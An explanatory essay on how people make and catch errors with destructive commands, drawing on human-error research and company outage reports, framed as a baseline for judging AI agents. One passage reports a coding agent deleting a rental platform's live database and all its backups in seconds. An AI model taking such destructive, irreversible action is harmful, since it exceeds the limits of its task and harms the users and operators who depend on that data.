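# How people recognise or miss dangerous commands, and what this shows about AI agents

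## Kinds of human error and the steps between a command and its harm

A dangerous command is an action that can cause large or irreversible harm, such as deleting a live database, sending an oversized order to a stock exchange or giving a drug to the wrong patient. Since the 1970s, psychologists and safety engineers have studied how competent people come to take such actions, how often they notice in time, and which safeguards help. Companies now let AI agents run commands on their computers, and they can use this research to compare the agents with people.

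GitHub, a service that stores software projects, once destroyed its own live database. An engineer was upgrading the system that runs automatic tests on new code. Before each run, the system deleted and re-created a database to give the tests a clean start, but a configuration error pointed it at the live database. The engineer's account, GitHub's *Today’s Outage*, reports that staff restored a backup but may have lost changes users had made since the backup. DigitalOcean, a cloud-hosting company, had nearly the same accident on 5 April 2017, when an automated test ran with the live system's credentials. According to DigitalOcean's *Update on the April 5th, 2017 Outage* (2017), engineers found the deletion within three minutes of the first alerts, began recovery within ten and had everything back in just under five hours. The company lost no data because it kept a copy of the database that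 applied each change only after a delay.

Two very similar errors thus led to different amounts of harm. To explain the difference, we have to consider both the error and the circumstances around it.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Much of the vocabulary comes from the British psychologist James Reason and his book *Human Error* (1990). Reason defines an error as a planned sequence of activities that fails to reach its goal "without the intervention of some chance agency", a definition that *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) quotes from one of his later books. Under this definition, pedestrians who fail to cross the road because space debris hits them have not erred, but a golfer whose sliced ball reaches the green by bouncing off a tree has.

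Because the definition refers to a plan, Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. In a slip, the plan was right but the person did something they did not intend. In a lapse, the person forgot a step or an intention. In a mistake, the person acted as intended but the plan was wrong.

A violation is a knowing departure from a rule, whether or not the person means harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says violations are usually well-meaning and rarely malicious. People cut corners to get the job done, often because the task or equipment is badly designed. Reason took up the subject after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986. Darby relates that a slip left the reactor running at too low a power, and the operators then deliberately continued their test against the safety rules. Attention and memory could explain the slip, but Reason also had to look at motives and institutions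 to explain the decision to continue. Breaking a rule usually saves time immediately, and on most days nothing bad happens as a result.

### Three levels of performance

To explain why the types differ, Reason borrowed a model from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer. Rasmussen had helped to design a reactor control room and had studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits, as the essay *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts. Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, distinguished three levels at which skilled people work:

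- At the skill-based level, a practised routine runs without conscious attention, and the person often cannot say what information guides it.
- At the rule-based level, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a known rule, learned from experience, a colleague or a manual.
- At the knowledge-based level, no known rule fits. The person has to state the goal, think of possible plans and test them, either by trial or against a mental model of how the system works.

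People can use the same instrument reading differently at each level. Someone following a rule takes it as a cue for a known procedure, while someone reasoning through a new case takes it as evidence about what is happening inside the machine. Rasmussen's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had foreseen. Another described a crew still trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

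Reason's Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS) places slips and lapses at the skill-based level and divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. It also puts the levels in order, as King Saud University's *Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), a set of lecture slides on Reason's 1990 book, explains. People do routine work automatically, occasionally checking whether their actions are going to plan and whether the plan is still adequate. Slips and lapses arise mainly when a person misses such a check or makes it at the wrong moment. When a check reveals a problem, the person looks for a familiar pattern and applies the rule that goes with it. They turn to slow reasoning only after several rounds of this have failed. People put off this reasoning even when their rules are not working, according to SKYbrary's *Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS)* (2023), an entry in an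 aviation-safety reference work.

So a slip happens before the person knows of any problem, while a mistake happens when they try to solve one. This is part of why mistakes are harder to detect. The action matches the plan, so comparing the two reveals no error.

Slips and rule-based mistakes both tend to be what Reason calls "strong but wrong", where a frequent and familiar response replaces the correct one. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) attributes about 40 percent of absent-minded slips to strong habits that intrude on a different task. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died. The practice that had made him fluent on that route also made the error likely once the vehicle changed.

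Deleting an old database can go wrong in all of these ways. Suppose an administrator has to back up a retired customer database, check that no program still uses it, and then delete it. Another server has a live database with the same name.

| Type | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Skill-based | The administrator types the right delete command into the wrong window, and it runs on the live server. |
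| Lapse | Skill-based | A phone call interrupts the job. The administrator comes back and deletes the database without having made the backup. |
| Rule-based mistake | Rule-based | The administrator follows a rule that usually works, "no changes for ninety days means nobody needs it". The yearly tax report still reads this database every January. |
| Knowledge-based mistake | Knowledge-based | The storage system is new to the administrator, who reasons that the backup will survive the deletion. The system keeps the two together and erases both. |
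| Violation | Outside GEMS | Policy requires a colleague's approval. The colleague is at lunch, and the administrator goes ahead alone. |

The command log could look much the same in most of these rows. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what the administrator intended and believed. Even then, some errors fit no single category, as HSE concedes.

### The chain from command to harm

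Six steps lie between a situation and the harm that results: reading the situation, forming a plan, acting, detecting the error, correcting it, and limiting the damage. Detection and correction are separate steps because an operator can notice a deletion at once and still be unable to undo it. Limiting the damage is listed last, but it can begin earlier because some defences work before anyone notices a problem.

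An outage at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, shows the whole chain from command to harm, with times. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes how engineers set out to replace the credentials that the company's storage service, R2, used to reach its stored data. They had a sound plan to create new credentials, install them in the live service, then delete the old ones. At 20:19 they ran the two installation commands but left out the parameter that names the live environment, so both commands acted on the default environment, a development copy. At 20:37, believing that the live service had its new credentials, they deleted the old ones.

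That deletion was the dangerous command, and it went exactly as intended. What had failed was the reading of the situation behind it.

The deletion took time to spread through the system, so nothing showed for an hour. The service began to fail at 21:38 and alerts sounded at 21:45. The engineers suspected that the new credentials were spreading too slowly, so they made another set, which they installed at 22:30 with the same parameter missing. Six minutes later they found the real cause in the live service's release history, and by 22:45 the service was working again. It had taken seven minutes from the first failures to notice the problem, another 51 to find the error and nine to correct it. All writes failed during the outage, but only about 35 percent of reads did, because a cache in front of the storage kept serving copies of files. No stored data was lost.

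Even with this much detail, the error is hard to classify. Jones writes that the engineers omitted the parameter "inadvertently", which suggests a lapse. But they omitted it again two hours later, while looking for the fault, so they may not have known about the default. In that case the error was a mistake, and a reminder to include the parameter would do little for someone who saw no need for it.

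### Active errors and latent conditions

The Cloudflare engineers left out a parameter, and the company's process allowed that omission to take down a service. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes these two kinds of failure. Active errors are errors and violations by the people operating a system, and they cause harm immediately. Latent conditions are created by designers, managers and maintenance staff, and can have no effect for years until a local event triggers them. At Cloudflare, they included the default environment, the lack of any log showing which credentials the live service was using, and a two-person check that was only a custom.

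Most of the company's fixes addressed the latent conditions. Engineers must now confirm in the logs that the new credentials are in use before they delete the old ones, and they must make the change through a release tool that enforces the choice of environment. Six weeks earlier, the same storage service had been down for 59 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) attributed that outage to "human error and insufficient validation safeguards", so it too combined an error with a latent condition.

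Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up. An organisation can respond by blaming the person, with discipline, retraining and warning posters, or by repairing the system, asking how and why the defences failed. Reason grants that blame is emotionally satisfying and legally convenient, and that a few unsafe acts are egregious. But the same circumstances tend to provoke the same error in different people, so punishing one person leaves the causes in place for the next, as the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) also argues. Blame also discourages people from making the reports an organisation could use to find the situations that provoke errors.

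Reason's 1990 paper cites an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52 percent of them and design deficiencies 33 percent, yet Reason attributes only about 8 percent of all root causes to operators. That 8 percent matches the share of a single subcategory, failure to follow procedures, which made up 16 percent of the human performance problems. Poor training and poor documentation seem to have been counted as organisational failures. The figure depends heavily on this classification, and someone who blamed operators for more of the problems would get a larger figure from the same events.

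Reason also acknowledged that the theory was unfinished. He said that its terms were still vague, and that it would lose its value if investigators could recognise latent conditions only after an accident. The missing environment parameter is a fair test of that worry. A reviewer could have spotted the risky default beforehand, but would have had to pick it out from many others that never caused harm.

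### What a human baseline can mean

Here, an agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a command line, in a loop. The harness is the program around the model that runs its tool calls and determines which need approval; the model by itself can only output a request for a call, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a case in which a coding agent deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental platform, in nine seconds. In that case, the model generated the command and the harness ran it.

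To say whether such an agent is more or less careful than a person, we need a human baseline. This can be people's error rate (the number of errors per opportunity to make one) or their detection rate (the share of errors they notice in time, which differs by type of error). It can also be the mix of error types, or how much a given safeguard reduces harm.

A single error rate for skill-, rule- and knowledge-based errors would hide large differences between them. According to slides from King Saud University, people make far more skill- and rule-based errors than knowledge-based ones because they do far more routine work, but the rate per opportunity is much higher at the knowledge-based level. In an invented example, an administrator gets 0.5 percent of routine commands wrong and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones. In a week with 1,000 routine commands and ten unfamiliar ones, the administrator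 makes about eight errors, a rate of 0.8 percent. If a script takes over most of the routine work and leaves ten commands of each kind, the administrator's error rate rises to about 15 percent with no change in skill.

The probability of error also depends on a person's surroundings. Reason's 2008 chapter describes British studies of trains passing signals at danger, which found that a very large proportion of cases happened at a relatively small number of signals. A driver's record therefore depended partly on the route. Rasmussen had earlier argued against any single quantitative model of human performance and wanted separate models for defined kinds of work. HSE also warns against giving precise probabilities of human failure without the assumptions and data behind them.

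Agents add their own difficulty because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. An agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts has only about a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Anthropic adds that a test of an agent measures the model and the harness together. A low rate of destructive commands may therefore reflect a cautious model or a harness that blocked the destructive ones, just as a person's clean record may be partly due to a well-placed signal.

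## How system administrators run destructive commands by mistake

The Cloudflare engineers typed their deletion correctly, but they were wrong about the state of the live service. Researchers who study pilots and other operators discuss such errors under the heading of situation awareness: perceiving what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. The American engineer Mica Endsley set out the best-known model of it in 1995, with three levels:

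- Level 1, perception: the person notices the relevant facts, such as an altitude reading or the name of a server.
- Level 2, comprehension: the person works out what those facts mean for the task.
- Level 3, projection: the person foresees what will happen next, including the effects of their own actions.

Each level depends on the one before it, so a pilot who misreads the altimeter will probably also misjudge the descent. Most errors in aviation seem to begin with perception. In 1996 Debra Jones and Endsley sorted the errors in incidents that aviation staff had reported to a confidential NASA scheme. About 76 percent were failures of perception, 20 percent of comprehension and 3 percent of projection. The figures come from people's own reports, and people may find it easier to report a missed reading than a failure to foresee something.

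At a command line, an administrator types instructions as text and gets text back, often with several windows open to different computers. To work safely, the administrator has to notice which computer a window is connected to, understand whether it holds live data and whether another copy exists, and predict what the command will destroy. The screen shows little of this. A window on a live system can look the same as one on a test system, apart from a few characters at the start of the line. The standard Unix deletion command, `rm`, looks the same whether its target is an empty folder or a company's only database, and with the options administrators commonly use, it prints nothing before it starts.

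### GitLab's database, January 2017

GitLab, which hosts software projects, ran its website on one live database server, db1. A standby, db2, kept a copy of its data so it could take over if db1 failed. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), a surge in load that evening left the standby so far behind that the copying stopped. To restart the copying, staff had to empty the data directory on db2 and copy everything from db1 again.

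An engineer emptied the directory on db2, as planned, and started the copying tool, which hung and printed nothing useful. After a few more tries, it reported that db1 allowed too few connections. The engineers raised that limit, but then the database would not restart until they lowered another setting, whose value had worked for almost a year. The tool still hung. The engineer had said at around eleven his time that he was going to sign off, but he stayed on when the copying problems appeared, according to a first account from GitLab (2017) the next day. He began to suspect that something in the directory on db2 was blocking the tool and decided to clear it again, but he ran the deletion on db1 instead. He noticed a second or two later and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained.

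In Reason's terms, the engineer made a mistake in planning and then a slip in carrying out the plan. The mistake was misunderstanding why the tool printed nothing. It was working normally and waiting for the live server to start sending data, which can take up to ten minutes, so clearing the directory on db2 would have fixed nothing. Another engineer knew about this wait but was not there, and neither GitLab's instructions nor the tool's official documentation made it clear. The slip was not noticing that he was working on db1, whose name differs from the standby's by one digit.

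He caught the slip himself, though GitLab has not said what made him notice the server's name. He caught it almost immediately, but the data was already gone and the backups had failed. The daily backup program was made for version 9.2 of the database software, while the server ran version 9.6, so every backup ended in an error. The program emailed warnings, but the receiving mail server rejected them. GitLab recovered most of the data only because the same engineer had happened to copy the database by hand six hours earlier, for an unrelated test. Moving that copy back from slow disks took about 18 hours, and the company permanently lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

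Afterwards, GitLab set out to change the command prompt on all its servers so that staff could tell them apart more easily. It also began taking hourly snapshots and monitoring its backups, and planned to make someone responsible for keeping data safe, since nobody had been responsible for testing recovery. It chose not to block engineers from running certain commands, arguing that a safer version of `rm` would prevent one kind of accidental deletion but leave many other ways to lose data.

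Inexperience does not explain the accident. GitLab's *How is team-member-1 doing?* (2017) announced the engineer's promotion to senior developer, for which he had qualified just before the outage. His manager credited him with moving the company to version 9.6 of the database "without a single glitch". The backups had been failing because of a mismatch with that version, a latent condition that nobody had noticed.

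### Amazon's storage service, February 2017

Four weeks later, an operator at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disabled S3, a storage service that many other companies relied on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the S3 team was investigating why its billing system was slow. At 9:37 in the morning, an authorised team member, following an established procedure, ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended.

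Some of the extra servers supported the index, which holds the location of every object stored in the region. Others supported the subsystem that finds space for new objects. Both subsystems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the safety checks took longer than expected. S3 was working normally again at 1:54 p.m., a little over four hours after the command. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the individual entries on its public status page because the editing program also depended on S3.

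The operator evidently believed that the command would remove only a few servers. AWS has not described what the operator saw on the screen or how anyone noticed the error. It writes only that the input was "entered incorrectly", which suggests a typing slip but could also describe a misunderstanding of what the input meant. In either case, a preview listing the affected servers and the subsystems they supported could have exposed the error, but AWS does not mention one.

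AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to stop before any subsystem falls below its minimum capacity. This limit is in effect a hard block, which the operator cannot override. The company also began checking whether its other tools had similar protection, and moved up its plan to divide the index into smaller parts that recover faster.

GitLab's new prompt was meant to help an engineer see which server a window was connected to. Amazon's limit applies whatever the operator sees or believes, but it covers only harm its designers could define in advance. At GitLab, emptying the directory was the normal repair on one server and a disaster on the other, so a similar limit would have had to distinguish the two servers.

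### Confusing live and test systems

GitLab's engineer mistook a live server for its standby. In the GitHub and DigitalOcean accidents, a faulty configuration made an automated test run against the live database. People can also run a command on the wrong target when a tool chooses the target for them.

In March 2019, the University of Cambridge lost data from its own installation of GitLab's software. An engineer was automating the process for restoring backups, and a programming error changed its default target from the test system to the live one. The engineer did not notice the change and ran a test, which overwrote the live system with an older backup. The university's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019) says that error pages and slow responses appeared early on, but the team attributed them to an unrelated surge in load that it was already dealing with. The team understood what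 had happened several minutes later, after the surge had eased and users had reported missing work.

The staff then struggled to work out whether their latest backup dated from before or after the accident. By the time they established that it was from before, they assumed users had begun rebuilding their projects, so they left the live system as it was. It lost almost 22 hours of changes, though users could retrieve nearly all of them from a separate copy. In both cases the staff had seen the relevant facts and misinterpreted them, so a more visible alarm might not have helped. The university removed the default target and now makes users type the target's name before a restore begins.

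GitLab had another such accident in 2022. An engineer was doing routine work in a development environment on a local computer, using a well-known tool. GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* (2022) says that the tool unexpectedly changed the live system instead, removing a component the databases needed. Nearly all traffic to the site, about 13 million requests, failed. Alarms sounded immediately, and staff found the cause within minutes. A clearer prompt probably wouldn't have helped much, because the engineer believed the work was local. GitLab was considering giving its engineers read-only access to live systems by default, which would limit the damage from such mistakes.

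### How much operators contribute to outages

When companies write about their accidents, they usually choose dramatic ones. *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) gives a more representative picture. It examines 138 failures that users could notice at three large, unnamed internet services. Operator error was the largest single cause at two of the services, while network problems caused 76 percent of failures at the third. The paper also collects earlier figures from other kinds of system, which vary widely.

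| System | Share of failures due to operators or human error |
|---|---|
| Tandem business computers, 1986 | 42 percent |
| Tandem business computers, 1989 | 15 percent |
| US public telephone network, 1990s | More than 50 percent |
| Three internet services, 2003 | 19 to 36 percent |

Part of the variation comes from how researchers count. Oppenheimer and colleagues attributed each failure to the first component to fail in a chain of events, while the Tandem studies used the last. But some of the variation is real, because software overtook operators as the main cause of failure in the three years between the two Tandem studies, which used the same method.

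The researchers also found that operator errors reached users more often than hardware and software failures did, even though they were no more frequent. Internet services keep spare machines so that users don't notice when one fails, but an operator tends to change files that control the whole service, so a mistake affects the spare machines too. Failures caused by operators also often took much longer to repair than others.

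Most of the operator errors at all three services were configuration errors, meaning mistakes in the settings that control how programs run and find each other. They generally happened during ordinary maintenance, such as upgrading software or replacing machines. Only a minority happened while someone was fixing another problem. The best-known accidents are unusual in this respect, because GitLab's engineer and Amazon's operator were both in the middle of a repair.

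Failure records show only the errors that had consequences. For *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (2004), Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues recorded the others too. They built a working auction site modelled on eBay and logged every command that 21 volunteers typed while running it. Fourteen volunteers were graduate students, and the rest were professional programmers and operations staff. The volunteers added servers, moved the database or looked for a fault that the researchers had planted. In 43 sessions, most lasting one to two hours, they made 42 errors, including 24 wrong configurations and 14 incorrect software restarts. Nineteen of the 42 errors slowed the site down or stopped it.

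Only two of the fourteen people who added a server, the simplest task, did it without error, even though they had written instructions. Five took the whole site offline by shutting down both web servers at once, which the task did not require. Some machines had two copies of the web server software installed, and on four occasions someone started the wrong one. The GitLab incident was similar, in that someone had to pick the right one of two similar options and little on the screen distinguished them.

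The five volunteers the researchers classed as experts made mistakes in a large share of their sessions, partly because they took on the hardest tasks. Four of them looked for a failing disk in the database machine, and three had not found it after about two hours. Two of those three had opened a log containing several messages about the disk but, as at Cambridge, did not grasp their significance and ignored them.

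Nagaraja and colleagues also built a system that tests an operator's changes on an isolated part of the site, using copies of real requests, before the changes go live. It would have caught 28 of the 42 errors but missed others, including unnecessary restarts.

These results come close to an error rate, at roughly one error per session. But the volunteers were new to the site, and many of them were students, so the figure is weak evidence about experienced staff on systems they know well. In *Human-Aware Computer System Design*, Bianchini, Martin and colleagues from the same group argued that engineers need to know the causes, types and likelihoods of human errors to design systems that withstand them. The evidence is still weakest on the likelihoods. In a 2004 field study, Rob Barrett and colleagues at IBM watched administrators in large corporate data centres and described how they planned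 and rehearsed complex procedures and tried to maintain situation awareness. Such observation does not yield a rate of destructive commands. More recent company reports, including those from Cambridge and GitLab, each describe a single accident, so they cannot show whether the 2003 shares still hold.

### The dispute over situation awareness

An investigator could blame almost every accident above on "loss of situation awareness", but critics think this explanation is too easy. In 1995 the psychologist John Flach warned that it can become circular. For example, an investigator might say that the engineer deleted the live database because he had lost situation awareness, and then cite the deletion as evidence that he had lost it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2017) lists the phrase among the labels that investigators use when they treat human error as the cause of an accident. He would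 rather treat the error as a symptom of deeper trouble in the system, and ask why the person's actions made sense at the time.

Before the database was deleted, the engineer was dealing with connection limits, a database that would not restart and a tool that printed nothing, and the server's name was one detail among many. Afterwards, anyone could see that the name was the fact that mattered, which makes it tempting to say that the engineer lost situation awareness. That label can also harm people, since investigators and courts have accused operators of losing situation awareness as though it were negligence.

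Endsley answered the critics in 2015, arguing that their objections rested on misunderstandings of the model, such as the idea that it describes only what happens in a person's head and leaves out the surroundings. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, supported Endsley and strongly endorsed the concept's practical value, while separating awareness from decision and action. This separation is relevant to the charge of circularity because a person can understand a situation and still hit the wrong key, or misunderstand it and be lucky, so the outcome alone does not show how good their awareness was.

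Researchers can also measure awareness before anything goes wrong. In a method Endsley developed in the 1980s, they freeze a simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask the operator what is happening and what will happen next. Comparing the answers with the true state of the simulation gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome. The method works well in experiments but does not help much with accident reports such as GitLab's, because nobody tested the administrator's awareness during the incident. *State-of-Science*, a review of the research, notes that situation awareness has no universally accepted definition and has provoked an unusual amount of disagreement.

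In accident reports, the three levels are more useful as questions than as a verdict. Asking what GitLab's engineer could perceive and how he understood the tool leads to two things a company can change, the similar server names and the missing documentation.

One of the services Oppenheimer and colleagues studied kept its records of past problems in a database, with a mirror copy on a second machine. Backups to tape had not run for a year and a half, and staff had given the fault low priority because the mirror existed. One night the disk with the main database failed. Later that evening, before anyone had noticed, an operator wiped and reinstalled the second machine, destroying the last copy. The researchers wondered whether this was really an operator error, since the operator did not know about the failed disk. They decided to count it as one, but called it understandable. They pointed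 out that systems that keep working after a part fails can leave their operators unaware that the safety margin has shrunk.

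## How experts recognise danger, and when they miss it

The operator who wiped the last copy of that database could see no sign that the main disk had failed. In many accidents, though, there are signs of danger that experienced people notice but beginners miss. In 1985 the American psychologist Gary Klein began interviewing fire commanders to learn how they chose what to do in seconds. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* relates that the first chief he met warned him the interview would be short, because "I don't make decisions", and said he just followed protocol.

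### The recognition-primed decision model

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports on interviews with 26 officers who averaged 23 years of experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and went back through it, asking at each point what the officer had known and what else he could have done. The interviews produced 32 incidents and 156 decision points, defined as moments when a different course of action was possible, even if the officer had not thought of one.

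At 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81 percent, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew at once what to do. Commanders compared options at only 18 points, and at the other 11 they had to invent a course of action. They made 132 of the decisions in under a minute. The researchers had overestimated how much commanders compare options. They had expected commanders under time pressure to compare only two, and thought even this was a radical idea.

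Klein called this a recognition-primed decision: a choice made by recognising a familiar type of situation and checking the first workable action in the mind, without comparing options. The model has five parts:

1. Cues. The commander notices features such as the colour of the smoke, and they match a type of fire he knows.
2. Goals. The type of fire tells him what he can achieve, such as putting it out or only getting people away from it.
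3. Expectations. It also tells him what should happen next, and how soon.
4. A typical action. One response comes to mind first, often with a second in reserve.
5. A mental run-through. If he has time, or if something about the case is unusual, he imagines carrying out the action. He goes ahead if it works, adjusts it if it nearly works, and otherwise turns to the next one.

In one of the incidents, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The commander considered three devices and chose one in less than a minute. The first was the usual rescue harness, which fastens from the front. She was face down, so his crew would have to turn her over, and when he pictured this, he saw that it would endanger all of them. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason. He then ordered the crew to bring out the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves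 to ladders, because it fastens from behind.

The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. The method quickly gave him a workable option, but he never looked for the best one.

Recognition of this kind resembles Rasmussen's rule-based level, but Klein and colleagues found no rule among the 156 decisions that a complete novice could have followed safely. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is no use to someone who can't tell when that is about to happen. One commander judged it by how spongy the roof felt underfoot, but all roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters. The rule "never delete a live database" has the same weakness, because every administrator would agree with it but could still fail to recognise that a database is live.

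### The hot, quiet house

About ten years before his interview, a captain led a crew into a house that had smoke but no visible fire. They found flames in a back room and sprayed them, but the flames kept returning and the room stayed hot. The captain usually left the ear flaps of his mask open, so he could feel how hot it was and hear how quiet the house had become. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. The fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon after he gave the order.

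The captain put his decision down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues attribute it to the fire not behaving as he expected. Judging by the house fires he knew, a fire this hot should have been loud, and the water should have cooled the room. He could tell that something was wrong before he could say what was causing it. The researchers counted only three decisions in which a mismatch like this prompted a change of plan.

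A mismatch is useful only to someone who knows what is normal. GitLab's engineer thought something was wrong when his copying tool printed nothing, although this was normal, and that mistake led to the deletion.

Even commanders with decades of experience lose this ability when a situation is new to them. One of the incidents was a fire at an oil pumping station, much bigger than anything the local chiefs had fought. They spent two days trying to work out what to do, deliberating far more than the other commanders in the study. One of them recalled that "our heads were like stone". The fire was contained after a week, largely thanks to consultants who had seen fires of that size before and immediately knew what was needed.

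### Doubts about the commanders' accounts

The captain was describing a fire from a decade earlier, and researchers who had not been there supplied the explanation. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued from experiments that people are often unaware of what influenced their judgments. If they are right, commanders might honestly report that they recognised a situation when something else had guided their decisions.

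Klein and colleagues anticipated the objection. They asked officers to recreate what they were seeing, hearing and thinking at a given moment, rather than just explain why they had acted. They also probed first for signs that an officer had compared options, so an officer who wanted to please them would have reported more comparing. Nineteen of the 32 incidents had happened within the previous year. Even so, they said the interviews were a source of hypotheses, not firm evidence for the model.

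This is a fair answer to the charge that the interviewers led the officers, but the 81 percent is still imprecise. The researchers decided what counted as a decision point. When an officer couldn't name an alternative, they asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. Under a stricter definition, many of the moments they classed as recognition would not count as decisions, so the share involving a comparison would rise. They also didn't formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

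The study also examined how commanders decided without assessing whether they were right, so we can't learn from it how often a commander felt uneasy in a safe house, or felt nothing before a floor gave way. Later experiments have addressed part of this problem. In 1995 Klein and others tested chess players, whose moves can be scored, and found that the first move a player thought of was usually far better than a random legal one. But chess is unusually easy to learn from, because the rules never change and every game has a clear result.

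### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize for his work on judgment, had spent his career showing how often confident people are wrong. He and Klein worked together for several years, expecting to disagree. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), report that they agreed on most of what matters. They accept that skilled intuition is recognition and set two conditions for trusting it:

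- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that are reliably related to what happens next.
- The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn the signs. But a share's price would already reflect any reliable public sign of its future value, so experience of picking shares makes people more confident without making them more skilled.

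Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues by going through cases with them. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the cues to train new nurses, so at least some of what experts notice can be taught once it has been put into words.

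Feeling right is poor evidence that the conditions for skilled judgment hold, since a lucky guess and a skilled judgment can feel the same. Professionals may also be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected the people he had picked.

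### Whether operators can learn to recognise a destructive command

Computers seem to meet the first condition well. The same command run on the same files in the same state will nearly always do the same thing. There are also valid signs of danger, such as the server's name, the amount of data and whether any programs are connected to it. These signs often don't appear on the screen, but an operator can usually look them up.

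The second condition is harder to meet. An operator who mistypes a command usually gets an error message within a second, and soon learns to type it correctly. Deleting the wrong target produces no error message, because the command itself has succeeded. At Cloudflare, nothing failed for an hour after the engineers deleted the credentials. If someone deletes a database that only the yearly tax report uses, the feedback may arrive months later and reach somebody else.

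Near misses can be worse than no feedback because people, like the physician, learn the wrong lesson from results that look good. An administrator who skips the backup check and never needs the backup saves ten minutes and concludes that the check is a waste of time.

Most operators have also never destroyed a live system, so they have had no chance to learn what the moments beforehand look like. They can partly make up for this by rehearsing accidents or reading other companies' accounts of them. Kahneman and Klein suggest that fire commanders similarly learn from fires they have only imagined or talked about, as well as those they have fought. It is uncertain how much skill people, or language models trained on such accounts, can get from reading alone.

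So an operator's unease deserves more weight than their confidence. An experienced administrator who feels that something is off loses little by stopping to check, even if the feeling is wrong. Feeling comfortable is weak evidence of safety, since the administrator would probably feel the same just before a kind of accident they had never seen.

### Why people miss rare dangers

People who know the signs well still miss them more often when they seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers had no time limit, yet they missed 30 percent of the tools when only one picture in a hundred contained one, compared with 7 percent when half the pictures did.

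Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, attributes much of the effect to a change in how much evidence people want before they say a target is present. When targets are rare, people want more evidence, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people also look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Wanting more evidence for rare things is sensible in everyday life, because someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is almost certainly mistaken. It causes trouble when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

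Some psychologists suspected that volunteers were simply pressing the key too fast after answering "no" hundreds of times. When allowed to correct their last answer, the volunteers caught many of their misses. Haste is less likely to explain misses by specialists reading real scans. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested such specialists at a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They added so few at a time that cancer still appeared in only about 1 percent of cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one sitting, knowing it was an experiment.

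In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the later session, at least one of the six found each of those 15, and seven were found by all six, so the cancers were visible. But the sessions differed in more than the number of cancers. A false alarm in the later session did not send a healthy woman for more tests, which may have made the radiologists more willing to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the difference in setting but doubt that it explains the result, since they would expect people to try harder with real patients.

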